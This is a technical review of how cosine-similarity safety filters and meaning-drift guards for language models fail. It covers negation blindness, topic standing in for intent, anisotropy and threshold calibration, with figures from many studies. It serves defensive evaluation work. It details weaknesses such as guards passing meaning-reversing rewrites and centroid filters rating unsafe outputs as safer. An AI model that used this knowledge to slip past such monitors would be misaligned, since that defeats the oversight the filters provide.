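Frias tested the production drift guard on 56 rewrites that broke the meaning and 15 that preserved it. The rewrites that broke the meaning scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, all above the guard's threshold of 0.60, so the guard caught none of them. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.9608. The rewrites that preserved the meaning scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so they passed too. A guard with these results may seem to work perfectly in daily use because it never raises a false alarm.

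A stricter threshold would not have helped, because the guard's balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58 even with a cutoff tuned on the test data. Its scores were worst for changes an operator might easily overlook. When "must" became "should", the AUROC was 0.000 on the first set of texts and 0.125 on the second. For changed quantities or units, it was 0.160 and 0.067. Negation was closer to chance, at 0.433 and 0.442. Each kind of change had only a few examples, so their ranking is uncertain, but a test set that covers only negation would clearly leave out important cases.

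Frias then tried three repairs. An isolated session with no access to the earlier texts or the code wrote the second set, so that set is the better test of whether a repair would work elsewhere. In the table, 0.5 is chance, and the inference model's figures are AUROCs.

| Repair | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the encoder that did best in the audit | 0.485 | 0.433 |
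| Combine cosine with lexical overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use an inference model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

An inference model reads two sentences together and judges whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The 95% confidence interval for its performance on the separate set runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model may have moderate skill or none.

The combined rule looked promising on the first set of examples but failed on a separate set, so a team that tested it only on its own examples would have had good reason to ship it. In the first set, faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 with their originals, while rewrites that broke the meaning averaged about 0.65. High overlap was therefore a useful warning that the meaning had changed. In the separate set, faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.06 to 0.79, so high overlap was no longer much use as a warning.

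The audit has only ten pairs for each combination of task, decision and overlap, so most results at a single overlap level are compatible with chance, and bge's 0.90 has a confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.00. One annotator supplied the labels, and a single language model generated the texts, which were mostly short software and clinical instructions. Even the isolated session used a model rather than an independent person. Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. The evidence is strong enough to reject an untested cosine threshold as a check on meaning, but not to choose an encoder by its rank.

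### Negation in general-purpose encoders

Larger experiments confirm that encoders handle negation poorly, though the failures are less dramatic. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", a paraphrase that human raters had judged almost equivalent. Eight of nine encoders gave the negation a higher cosine than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95. With gte-base, the negation scored 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

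In Cao's test, eight general-purpose encoders ranked the paraphrase above a simple negation in 77.25% of cases on average, with a range of 72.55% to 83.64%. Guessing would give 50%. The naive version of Frias's test produced near-zero AUROCs. The results probably differ because Cao took paraphrases from the STS Benchmark, where equivalent sentences often share many words, while Frias used restatements that shared almost none. A filter's failure rate will therefore depend on how freely its users rephrase things.

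Cao also used a harder test, SemAntoNeg, in which sentences combine negation with antonyms and the encoder must pick the true paraphrase from three candidates. The eight encoders averaged 58.64%, while two older sentence encoders averaged 33.32%, no better than guessing. One of the older pair, all-mpnet-base-v2, belongs to a family that lightweight filters still use. The best result, 81.78%, came from an encoder built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, but two other encoders of this type scored below 60%.

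Cao's remedy leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the coordinates that help separate paraphrases from negations. For each training example, the program takes a coordinate's contribution to the cosine with the paraphrase and subtracts its contribution to the cosine with the negation. It averages the differences over all examples and scales them so that the largest is 1. If the result for coordinate k is v_k, its weight is

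w_k = e^(a·v_k) / Σ e^(a·v_i)

where the constant a controls how far the weights depart from equality. The program multiplies each coordinate of the embedding by its weight before computing the cosine. With only 200 training examples from SemAntoNeg, average accuracy on the rest rose from about 59% to 74%. Weights from simple negations raised it by only 2.4 points. The gain supports Frias's conclusion that the vectors hold information that a plain cosine underuses. The poor transfer from simple to complex negation is a warning that a correction may work only for the kinds of change in its training data.

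### Training encoders on negation

A more thorough remedy is to train the encoder itself. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) did this with all-mpnet-base-v2 in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*. They had a language model write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 ordinary sentences. A hedged sentence expresses less certainty, as in "I will probably go to school". Contrastive training then moved each original sentence closer to its hedged versions and further from its negated ones.

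In one of their examples, before training, "Global warming is real" had a cosine of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". After training, the first score was 0.39 and the second was 0.85.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR (chance is 25) | 8.10 | 40.56 |
| Average of four negation tests | 32.13 | 54.17 |
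| General retrieval | 43.10 | 35.75 |
| Agreement with human similarity ratings | 80.28 | 77.49 |

Each NevIR item has two contrasting queries and two documents, and the encoder gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. An encoder that ignores the contrast ranks the same document first both times and gets none, so its score can fall far below chance. After training, the encoder scored well above chance but still failed on most NevIR items and had become worse at ordinary search.

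For some safety checks, the hedging examples could do harm. Truong and colleagues treat hedged sentences as near-equivalents, and their list of hedging words includes "should". This training may therefore bring "You must stop" and "You should stop" closer together. Weakening "must" to "should" was among the changes that the drift guard handled worst, but nobody has tested the trained encoder on that guard's texts. In a separate run without hedging examples, the average on the negation tests was slightly higher, at 55.57, but retrieval fell further. To detect weakened obligations, a developer would need to use them as negatives in training.

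Some negations don't contain the word "not". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, by Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, classifies the forms of negation and provides two benchmark datasets. Truong and colleagues distinguish negated verbs, words such as "nobody" and "never", prefixes and suffixes such as "un-" and "-less", and antonyms. Either scheme can serve as a checklist for the opposite-decision cells of a matched-pairs test.

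### Negation in image filters

Filters that compare images with written anchors have a severe form of the same problem. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, tested CLIP on photographs with known contents. For queries of the form "a cat", an image that contained the object outscored one that didn't 88% of the time. Queries of the form "no cat" produced almost the same rankings, with a correlation of 0.94, when they should have reversed them. An image without the object therefore outscored one with it only 11.2% of the time for the negated queries. For five versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained further on negation or sentence structure, the figure was between 9.3% and 19.0%.

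The text vectors did contain a usable signal for negation. Alshehri and colleagues subtracted the vector for the plain phrase from the vector for its negation and found that the difference pointed in a similar direction for different objects. Ranking images by this direction alone gave the correct order 70% of the time. In the complete vector, the named object contributed so much more to the score that the negation had almost no effect.

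An allow-list anchor such as "a photo with no weapons" would therefore tend to favour photos with weapons. To keep negation out of the anchor, the filter can score the concept "weapon", convert the score to an estimated probability p that a weapon is present, and use 1 − p in ordinary code. Alshehri and colleagues got the correct order 88.7% of the time with this method. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports a similar weakness in two encoders for sound and text, which placed a negated description at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase.

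### Topic and intent

The difficult pairs for a harm filter are often a harmless request and a harmful one that share a subject and most of their words, like the questions about phishing, with no negation involved. Search training does little to separate such pairs. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) notes that texts about computer security tend to have high similarities by default, partly because they share terminology.

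A harm filter that detects only topic can still produce good test results. Ronchetti found that nearest-neighbour voting on sentence embeddings ranked long harmful prompts above harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81. The same method scored only 0.46 to 0.56 at judging whether an answer agreed with a source passage, a task that keeps the topic almost constant. If the harmful prompts in a test set concern weapons and the harmless ones concern cooking, an encoder can separate them by topic without detecting intent. Such a test set makes the filter look better than it is, which is the opposite of the error in Frias's naive design, where encoders looked worse than they were.

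An earlier detector for models with hidden harmful behaviour scored responses against a single centroid computed from known safe responses, but the harmful responses in that work also differed in topic from the safe ones. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested the same score as an allow-list filter and removed the topic difference by comparing safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts. On two collections with human labels, the centroid's AUROC across four encoders was only 0.457 to 0.545. Response length alone reached 0.529 on one collection and 0.595 on the other.

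The geometry explains how similarity to safe examples can even favour unsafe ones. Let s be the average vector of the safe responses and u the average of the unsafe ones, with every individual embedding scaled to length 1. The average score of safe responses minus that of unsafe responses is

gap = (s · s − u · s) / ‖s‖

Suppose the unit vectors for safe responses average to s = (0.5, 0.1) and those for unsafe responses average to u = (0.7, 0). Then s · s is 0.26 and u · s is 0.35. Dividing the difference by the length of s, about 0.51, gives a gap in mean cosine similarity of about −0.18, so unsafe responses score as safer on average. This can happen when unsafe responses to a set of prompts are more uniform than safe ones, because the average of unit vectors is longer when the vectors are more alike. Adding safe examples cannot reveal the problem, because the sign of the gap depends on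 u.

A filter can avoid the inversion by scoring along the direction s − u. In the example, safe responses then correctly score higher than unsafe ones, averaging −0.09 against −0.14. On the real data, this raised the AUROC to between 0.588 and 0.738, and Kadadekar found that 80 to 634 labelled unsafe responses were enough to recover most of the improvement. A trained linear classifier did better, with an AUROC of 0.632 to 0.843. The embeddings therefore carry some information about safety even when the topic is fixed, but similarity to a safe average captures it poorly.

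These AUROCs correspond to very high error rates. Kadadekar set the thresholds to let through about 5% of unsafe responses. With the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the centroid filter wrongly rejected about 92% of the safe responses in one human-labelled collection and 94% in the other. Scoring along s − u still rejected about 92% and 83%. These figures were measured on a model's responses, so they don't give the error rate of a prompt filter, but they show how much worse a cosine filter can perform when topic no longer helps it.

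### False alarms on harmless look-alikes

Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones need their own test, because an overall false-positive rate can hide errors on them. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested LangKit's injection detector, a deny-list filter that compares prompts with known jailbreaks by cosine similarity. It caught 40.6% of 1,844 malicious prompts, and 80.9% of the prompts it flagged were malicious. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.9% of the 9,543 harmless prompts.

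That rate is a poor measure of how the filter handles look-alikes. One source of the prompts was XSTest, a collection that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" Zizzo and colleagues reserved a fifth of its 450 prompts for testing. Even if the filter had blocked all 90, its overall false-positive rate would have risen by less than one percentage point.

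The difference can be large for other defences. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports on two methods that refused fewer than 1% of ordinary questions about science, mathematics and programming. On XSTest, the unprotected model already refused 12.22% of harmless prompts, and the two methods added 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points. *SelfGuard* (2026) reports that its jailbreak detector for models that accept images and text raised false alarms on 18.35% of harmless queries with safety-related wording. The rates were lower for harmless role-play and for images that didn't match their text.

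Trained guard models can do much better. The guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.80% of harmless XSTest prompts, and a faster successor in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) flagged 4.00%. These rates can serve as targets for a cosine filter. Published results for cosine filters rarely separate look-alikes from ordinary prompts, so anyone planning to rely on one should ask for its false-positive rate on harmless look-alikes or measure it.

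XSTest is a convenient start, but a deployment also needs look-alikes from its own subject area. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes 18 types that testers can use as a guide, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, professional contexts, historical discussion, satire and crime in fiction. For each harmful anchor in the bank, a tester can write a harmless question with similar vocabulary and a harmful paraphrase with different vocabulary, then compare their scores. The paraphrases are harmful requests, so they should stay inside the test environment. Someone who didn't write the reference bank should write the test prompts, for the same reason that Frias used separately written texts. *SelfGuard*'s 18.35% came from 218 prompts and has a margin of error of about five points either way. With only a few dozen look-alikes the margin is wider, so a test that small can reveal a bad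 filter but isn't enough to confirm that a filter is good.

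## Checking how the encoder spreads its vectors

A cosine filter can also fail because the encoder's vectors all point in nearly the same direction. Unrelated texts then have high cosines, and the scores of matches and mismatches may differ by only a few hundredths. Researchers call this anisotropy, but the word covers two problems. The vectors may share a large common part, or they may vary much more in a few directions than in the others. A developer can check for both with unlabelled texts before choosing any anchors.

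### How a shared direction raises the scores

Suppose every embedding has length 1, and a share a of its squared length lies along one common direction u. Each embedding can then be written as

v = √a · u + √(1 − a) · w

where w has length 1, stands at a right angle to u and holds everything specific to the text. In the dot product of two such embeddings, the terms that mix u with w are zero because of the right angle. What remains is

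cos(v₁, v₂) = a + (1 − a) r

where r is the cosine between the two specific parts. With a = 0.92, two unrelated texts (r = 0) score 0.92, and two moderately related ones (r = 0.5) score 0.96. Even if the specific parts pointed in opposite directions (r = −1), the score would be 0.84, so a threshold of 0.80 would accept every possible pair.

The formula can also be written as r + a(1 − r), so the common part raises the scores of unrelated texts the most. Real encoders fit this pattern. When Tacheny compared the scores six encoders gave to the same sentence pairs, the average gap between two encoders was 0.332 for pairs that people considered unrelated and 0.080 for near-paraphrases.

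A common part of constant size doesn't change the order of the scores, so the closest anchor and the AUROC stay the same. A developer can correct the threshold. For example, a cutoff of 0.5 for r becomes 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.96.

The order can change when the share differs from text to text. With shares a₁ and a₂, the cosine is

cos(v₁, v₂) = √(a₁a₂) + √((1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)) r

An anchor with a share of 0.92 scores 0.950 against an unrelated input with a share of 0.98, but only 0.921 against a related input (r = 0.5) with a share of 0.80. The unrelated input ranks higher, and no threshold can correct that. A large common part is therefore mainly a problem for thresholds, while large variation along a few directions damages the ranking.

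### From narrow cones to rogue dimensions

In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found both problems in older embeddings that give each word one fixed vector. The average of all the word vectors was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical vector. After they subtracted it, about 10 of the 300 directions held far more variance than the rest, and the top two largely reflected how frequent a word was. To fix both problems, they subtracted the average and then removed roughly one leading direction for every 100 coordinates, which improved results on 21 sentence-similarity datasets by 4% on average.

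Language models that adjust each word's vector to its context are more extreme. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in three such models. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh said the vectors occupy a narrow cone.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a few coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions. They split each cosine into the contributions of the vectors' 768 coordinates. In layer 11 of XLNet, another language model, one coordinate supplied 99.6% of the average cosine between random words. In layer 11 of BERT, a single coordinate largely determined which pairs of words looked most alike. When they removed it, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variation in the old ones.

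The values in the rogue dimensions depended strongly on full stops and on the first position in the text. In GPT-2 and XLNet, setting the dominant ones to zero barely changed the models' predictions. Cosine similarity therefore depended mostly on values that hardly affected those predictions. A filter that uses the last token's vector could score prompts partly by whether they end in a full stop.

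### Whether anisotropy does harm

Other researchers found that anisotropy can be useful. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) trained three language models on nine tasks, with an added penalty that could make the variance either more even or less even. Making it less even improved performance in most cases. In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus and Attieh (2024) suggest an explanation. Vectors can't be both perfectly evenly spread and tightly clustered, and training a linear classifier pulls each class into a cluster. In four experiments, two of them with embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the vectors became less evenly spread as the clusters became tighter.

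Clusters would help a harm filter if they separated harmful from harmless texts, so a perfectly even spread isn't the goal. But these results come from models with a trained classifier, which, unlike cosine, can learn to ignore an unhelpful coordinate. Mickus and Attieh observe that an even spread helps mainly in tasks that rank pairs by degree of similarity, which is also how a cosine filter scores its inputs. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, and builders of cosine filters have more reason to heed the warnings.

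Part of the dispute is about how to measure anisotropy. Many studies used the average cosine between random pairs of vectors. Rudman and Eickhoff point out that this average approaches 1 when the vectors' mean is far from zero, and is about 0 when the mean is zero, even if the vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. It therefore detects a large component shared by the vectors but can miss a dominant direction of variation.

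### Parupudi's comparison of metrics

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested when cosine is the wrong measure for sentence embeddings. Parupudi compared cosine with 18 other metrics that need no training, including straight-line distance, sums of absolute differences and rank correlation, on 19 encoders with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. Ten are sentence encoders trained for comparison by cosine, and nine are ordinary language models. The correct answers came from seven datasets: three with graded similarity ratings, two with paraphrase labels, and two with labels for whether one sentence follows from another. The main score was the Spearman correlation between a metric's values and these answers.

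Parupudi measured the share of total variance that lies in the most variable coordinate of each of 19 encoders. In nine of them the share was above 1%, and Parupudi calls these crowded. The other ten were well spread.

| Average result | Nine crowded encoders | Ten well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine's correlation with the correct answers | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Gain from the best alternative metric | 0.055 | 0.001 |
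| Change in cosine's correlation after removing ten leading directions | +0.093 | −0.014 |

Using rank correlation on every dataset gained 0.053, so the gain of 0.055 doesn't depend on choosing the best measure for each one. Rank correlation replaces each coordinate's value with its rank, so a huge coordinate counts only as the largest. Sums of absolute differences gained 0.028. Straight-line distance was slightly worse than cosine, since a large coordinate dominates both.

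The largest coordinate's share of the variance predicted the gain across the 19 encoders, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without the outlier GPT-2. Parupudi also found that model size doesn't explain the split between language models and sentence encoders. At about 7 billion parameters, the language model Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.067 and the sentence encoder SFR-Embedding-Mistral gained 0.004. The split appeared in every type of task, and scaling all vectors to length 1 changed the average gain by less than 0.001.

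To test whether the crowded directions cause the problem, Parupudi removed the directions along which each encoder's vectors vary most. Removing one raised cosine's average correlation on the crowded encoders from 0.324 to 0.364, and removing ten raised it to 0.417. The advantage of the other metrics shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%, so the improvement didn't come just from having fewer directions. This is good evidence that the crowded directions cause the problem, although removing them may also remove other information.

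The repaired encoders still scored far below the well-spread ones, at 0.417 against 0.602. Anyone who can choose their encoder would probably gain more by switching to a well-spread one than by repairing a crowded one. The same repair removed useful information when applied to the well-spread encoders, so it shouldn't be a routine step.

Parupudi used short, mostly English texts, and none of the datasets has harm labels. The closest evidence for a filter comes from the four datasets with yes-or-no answers, where the best alternative raised the crowded encoders' AUROC by 0.028 on average. A good spread also doesn't solve the problem of wording, since the well-spread encoders averaged a correlation of only 0.236 on PAWS, which tests paraphrase detection with scrambled sentences.

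### Training is an imperfect guide

Contrastive training usually spreads vectors out, and ordinary language-model training usually doesn't. Two encoders in Parupudi's study are exceptions. E5-Mistral-7B had contrastive training, but its vectors are crowded together, and other metrics beat cosine on it. Multilingual BERT is an ordinary language model, but its vectors count as spread out, and the other metrics didn't improve on cosine.

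| Encoder | Trained for cosine | Variance in the largest coordinate | Mean cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 41.1% | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 15.0% | 0.572 |
| Mistral-7B | No | 3.2% | 0.466 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | Yes | 2.6% | 0.406 |
| BERT | No | 1.5% | 0.549 |
| Multilingual BERT | No | 0.5% | 0.445 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | Yes | 0.4% | 0.018 |
| BGE-base | Yes | 0.3% | 0.316 |
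| E5-large | Yes | 0.2% | 0.696 |

Multilingual BERT is a weak exception because its overall geometry is similar to ordinary BERT's, even though the two models fall on opposite sides of the 1% line. On a broader measure, which estimates how many directions the vectors use, multilingual BERT scores 0.069 and ordinary BERT scores 0.065, while all-MiniLM-L6 scores 0.371. E5-Mistral-7B is a more important exception in practice because it is a sentence encoder, and a developer could easily assume that sentence encoders are safe to use with cosine.

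The last two columns often order the encoders differently. E5-large has a higher random-pair cosine than Qwen2.5-7B, but its variance is much more evenly spread. E5-large's vectors share a large component, which makes a threshold of 0.6 useless but leaves the similarity ranking largely intact. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single coordinate holds 15% of the variance, which makes the ranking less reliable too.

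### Raw hidden states

The check matters most for filters that compare a language model's internal states. These filters are attractive because the model computes the states anyway, but its training usually hasn't made them suitable for comparison by cosine. kNNGuard, for example, standardizes the model's hidden states before taking cosines, as Ronchetti describes.

The background level of cosine similarity differs between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the last hidden states of different prompts have an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in a Llama model and a Mistral model, but about 0.8 in a Pythia model.

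The spread can also differ within one model, depending on how the vectors are taken from it. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a type of language model that reads text by updating a fixed-size internal state. For ten sentences on unrelated subjects, the final states had an average cosine of 0.9999, with a standard deviation of 0.000044. Averaging vectors over the whole text in the same model gave a mean of 0.453 and a standard deviation of 0.328. A common 16-bit number format has steps of about 0.0005 just below 1, so nearly all of the final-state cosines would round to exactly 1 in that format.

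Switching to a different metric would help little with most popular sentence encoders. all-MiniLM-L6 spreads its vectors well, yet Kadadekar's centroid filter still failed with it, so crowding probably didn't cause the failure. A spread check doesn't measure whether an encoder separates safe from unsafe texts.

### Measuring an encoder

The check needs only a sample of texts and a few lines of code.

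1. Collect a few thousand varied texts without duplicates, and encode them exactly as the filter will, with the same prefix, layer and pooling method.
2. Compute the variance of each coordinate across the sample, and divide the largest variance by the sum of all of them.
3. Scale the vectors to length 1 and average them to get a vector m. For n texts, the mean cosine over all pairs of different texts is (n‖m‖² − 1)/(n − 1).

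The formula in step 3 gives the mean cosine without computing millions of cosines. The squared length of the sum of all vectors equals the sum of all n² dot products, and n of these compare a text with itself and equal 1. Subtracting those n and averaging the rest gives the formula. With 2,000 texts whose mean vector has length 0.5, the mean cosine is (500 − 1)/1,999, or about 0.25.

The average cosine depends on the texts chosen. Parupudi's mixed sentences averaged 0.018 with all-MiniLM-L6, well below the 0.100 to 0.209 for the medical texts in *From Small to Large*. A developer should measure a general sample and a sample of the filter's expected inputs. The general sample shows the effect of the encoder, and the difference between the two shows roughly how much the shared subject adds.

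Step 2 can miss a dominant direction that runs diagonally across many coordinates. In an extreme case, all the variance of a 384-number embedding could lie along one direction to which every coordinate contributes equally. Each coordinate would then hold only 0.26% of the variance, so the vectors would appear well spread. To rule this out, a developer can run a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, and check the share held by the leading one. In Parupudi's study, this share predicted the gain almost as well as the largest coordinate did, with a linear correlation of 0.94.

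The principal component analysis needs more texts than estimating the variance of a single coordinate. If a coordinate's values are roughly bell-shaped, 1,000 texts give its variance to within about 4.5% (one standard error). But Rudman and Eickhoff showed that vectors look less evenly spread than they are when the sample isn't much larger than the number of coordinates. A few thousand texts are enough for an encoder with 384 coordinates, while a hidden state with 4,096 may need tens of thousands.

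The results lead to different decisions:

| Largest coordinate or leading direction | Mean random-pair cosine | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Small share of the variance | Near 0 | Keep cosine |
| Small share of the variance | High | Keep cosine, and set the threshold from this encoder's own scores |
| Large share of the variance | Any | Switch to a well-spread encoder, or test the remedies below |

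Parupudi's 1% is a reasonable but imprecise cutoff for the largest coordinate's share of the variance. No encoder in the study had a share between 0.5% and 1.5%, so any cutoff in that range would have produced the same two groups. The 1% cutoff doesn't apply to the leading direction, which always holds at least as much variance as the largest coordinate. It's better to compare the leading direction's share with that of an encoder known to work well with cosine.

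### Choosing a remedy

A developer can choose from four simple remedies. Centring subtracts the sample's average vector from every embedding. Standardizing also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary equally. The third option is to centre the vectors and remove the directions in which they vary most, and the fourth is to compare the unchanged vectors by rank correlation.

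An invented example shows how the remedies differ. The first coordinate has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, and the other two have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The anchor text has the vector (25, 1, −1). A related text has (15, 1, −1), which differs only in the first coordinate, and an unrelated text has (25, −1, 1).

| Comparison with the anchor | Related text | Unrelated text |
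|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Cosine after centring | −0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cosine after standardizing | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Cosine after removing the first coordinate | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Centring makes the problem worse here because it removes the large common part but leaves the first coordinate's variance, which then determines the result. Timkey and van Schijndel saw a milder version of this in real models when they compared the remedies on four sets of word pairs with human similarity ratings. Centring helped most models, but not the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates had exceptionally high variance. Standardizing worked best overall. Removing seven leading directions was generally effective but failed in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Rank correlation improved every layer of every model, though often by less.

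Centring therefore suits encoders like E5-large, with a large common part and evenly spread variance, although it can reverse a real effect if the sample's average reflects something else, such as text length. For a crowded encoder, standardizing is a sensible first attempt. Removing directions may work better. In Parupudi's study, removing ten raised the average correlation by 0.093, compared with 0.055 for switching metrics. Parupudi didn't test standardizing, so it's unclear which of the two would work better on sentences. Rank correlation needs no sample. It also works with ordinary vector-search software, because replacing each vector's values with their ranks and subtracting the average rank makes the cosine equal to the rank correlation.

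Removing directions is the riskiest option for a safety filter, because those directions may carry the information about harm. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) describes a method for detecting harmful prompts from a language model's internal states. The detector worked best with ten dimensions, and adding more steadily reduced its performance. If a leading direction overlaps with such a small set of dimensions, removing that direction could destroy the signal the filter uses.

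The sample used to compute the averages and directions can cause similar damage. Mu and Viswanath warn that the leading direction of a collection of news headlines may simply represent news. Similarly, a sample of only export-control questions could lead a developer to remove the topic that an allow-list is supposed to recognize. Centring a centroid filter on its own anchors is worse, because the centred anchors average to zero, which has no direction. The sample should therefore come from general texts or ordinary traffic, not from the reference bank.

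Some researchers go further and use whitening, which equalizes the variance in every direction and removes correlations between coordinates. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) applies it to hidden states from 600 prompts, adding 0.001 to every variance to keep the calculation possible. If the hidden states have more than 600 coordinates, as in most language models, the sample has no variance in some directions. Whitening then gives those directions a weight of 1,000 (1/0.001), which is higher than the weight of any direction in which the prompts varied. A new input that differs slightly in one of those directions could get a very different score. Standardizing avoids most of this risk because it estimates only one average and one standard deviation per coordinate.

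With any of these remedies, the filter must apply the same transformation, with the same stored values, to its anchors and its inputs. The developer should then compare recall and false-positive rates on labelled requests before and after the change, choosing a new threshold each time. In the invented example, both texts score above a threshold of 0.95 under plain cosine and below it after standardizing.

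## Choosing the decision rule and the threshold

A cosine filter needs a rule that turns similarities into a score and a threshold that turns the score into a decision. Developers often copy the threshold from a toolkit or an earlier project, but a threshold that is very strict in one filter can let almost anything through in another.

### Why thresholds don't carry over

In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) compared three encoders on the same sample of Reddit comments. The average cosine between two random comments was 0.111 with all-mpnet-base-v2, 0.520 with BGE-base and 0.924 with DeBERTa. DeBERTa is a language model that wasn't trained for sentence similarity, which probably explains its high average. The other two are both sentence encoders, but their averages differ by 0.41.

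A threshold of 0.60 would be strict with mpnet, only slightly above the background with BGE, and almost meaningless with DeBERTa. The average cosine distance between random pairs in DeBERTa is 0.076. Because distances can't be negative, at most 19% of random pairs (0.076/0.4) can be 0.4 or more apart, so at least 81% would pass the threshold.

Rescaling helps only a little, because encoders also differ in how widely their scores scatter and how they rank texts. The points halfway between the background and a perfect match, about 0.56 with mpnet, 0.76 with BGE and 0.96 with DeBERTa, are therefore not equivalent thresholds. Calibrated thresholds for matching similar pieces of program code also differed between encoders, by a factor of up to 1.73, in *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026).

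### How rare harm limits precision

Before setting a threshold, a developer has to decide how many false alarms the operator can tolerate. Suppose 0.1% of requests are harmful, and a filter has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 2%. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the filter catches 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, is 90/2,088, or about 4.3%. In general,

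precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. The table keeps recall at 90% and changes the other two.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 requests, 0.1% harmful | Precision, 0.1% harmful | Precision, 2% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,998 | 4.3% | 47.9% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 15.3% | 78.6% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47.4% | 94.8% |
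| 0.01% | 10 | 90.0% | 99.5% |

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the filter with a 2% false-positive rate would have a precision of 97.8%. Precision from such a test set is a poor guide to the operator's workload, so the developer should recalculate it for the expected share of harmful requests in traffic.

### Setting the threshold from harmless traffic

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, describe a way to keep false alarms within a fixed budget. They tested it on classifiers for unwanted emails, but it works with any fixed score, including a cosine. For a deny-list filter, the procedure is:

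1. Fix everything that affects the score, including the encoder, prefix, pooling method, anchors and any stored averages.
2. Collect at least 1,000 requests from the filter's own traffic that people have confirmed as harmless. Leave out any that served as anchors or helped to tune the filter.
3. Choose a false-positive budget α, such as 1%.
4. Score these requests and set the threshold from the highest scores, as explained below.
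5. Measure recall on a separate set of harmful requests, and reject the filter if recall is too low.

For a new input x and n harmless requests, Bista and colleagues compute

p(x) = (1 + number of harmless requests that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

and flag the input if p(x) is at most α. With 1,000 harmless requests and a budget of 1%, at most nine of them may score as high as the input, since 10/1,001 is just under 0.01 and 11/1,001 is above it. The filter therefore flags anything that scores above the tenth-highest harmless request. For an allow-list, the developer ranks confirmed on-topic requests instead, and the filter refuses anything below the tenth-lowest.

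The calculation works because a new harmless request from the same population is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of landing among the top ten of 1,001 is 10/1,001. This keeps the false-positive rate within the budget on average over the samples the developer might have drawn, but an individual sample can give a threshold that exceeds the budget. Here, the true rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of samples.

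A developer who needs more certainty can use the Neyman–Pearson rule, which *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) credits to Tong and colleagues. *VoteAlign* (2026), a detector for manipulated images, uses it too. The rule sorts the n harmless scores from lowest to highest and takes the k-th as the threshold, where k is the smallest number for which

Σ C(n, i) (1 − α)^i α^(n−i) ≤ δ, summed from i = k to n

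Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n, and δ is the accepted risk that the true false-positive rate exceeds α. With n = 1,000, α = 1% and δ = 5%, k is 996, so the threshold is the fifth-highest harmless score instead of the tenth-highest. The higher threshold lowers recall somewhat. For the same α and δ, the rule needs at least 299 harmless requests, because with fewer, even setting the threshold at the highest score doesn't give 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 1%.

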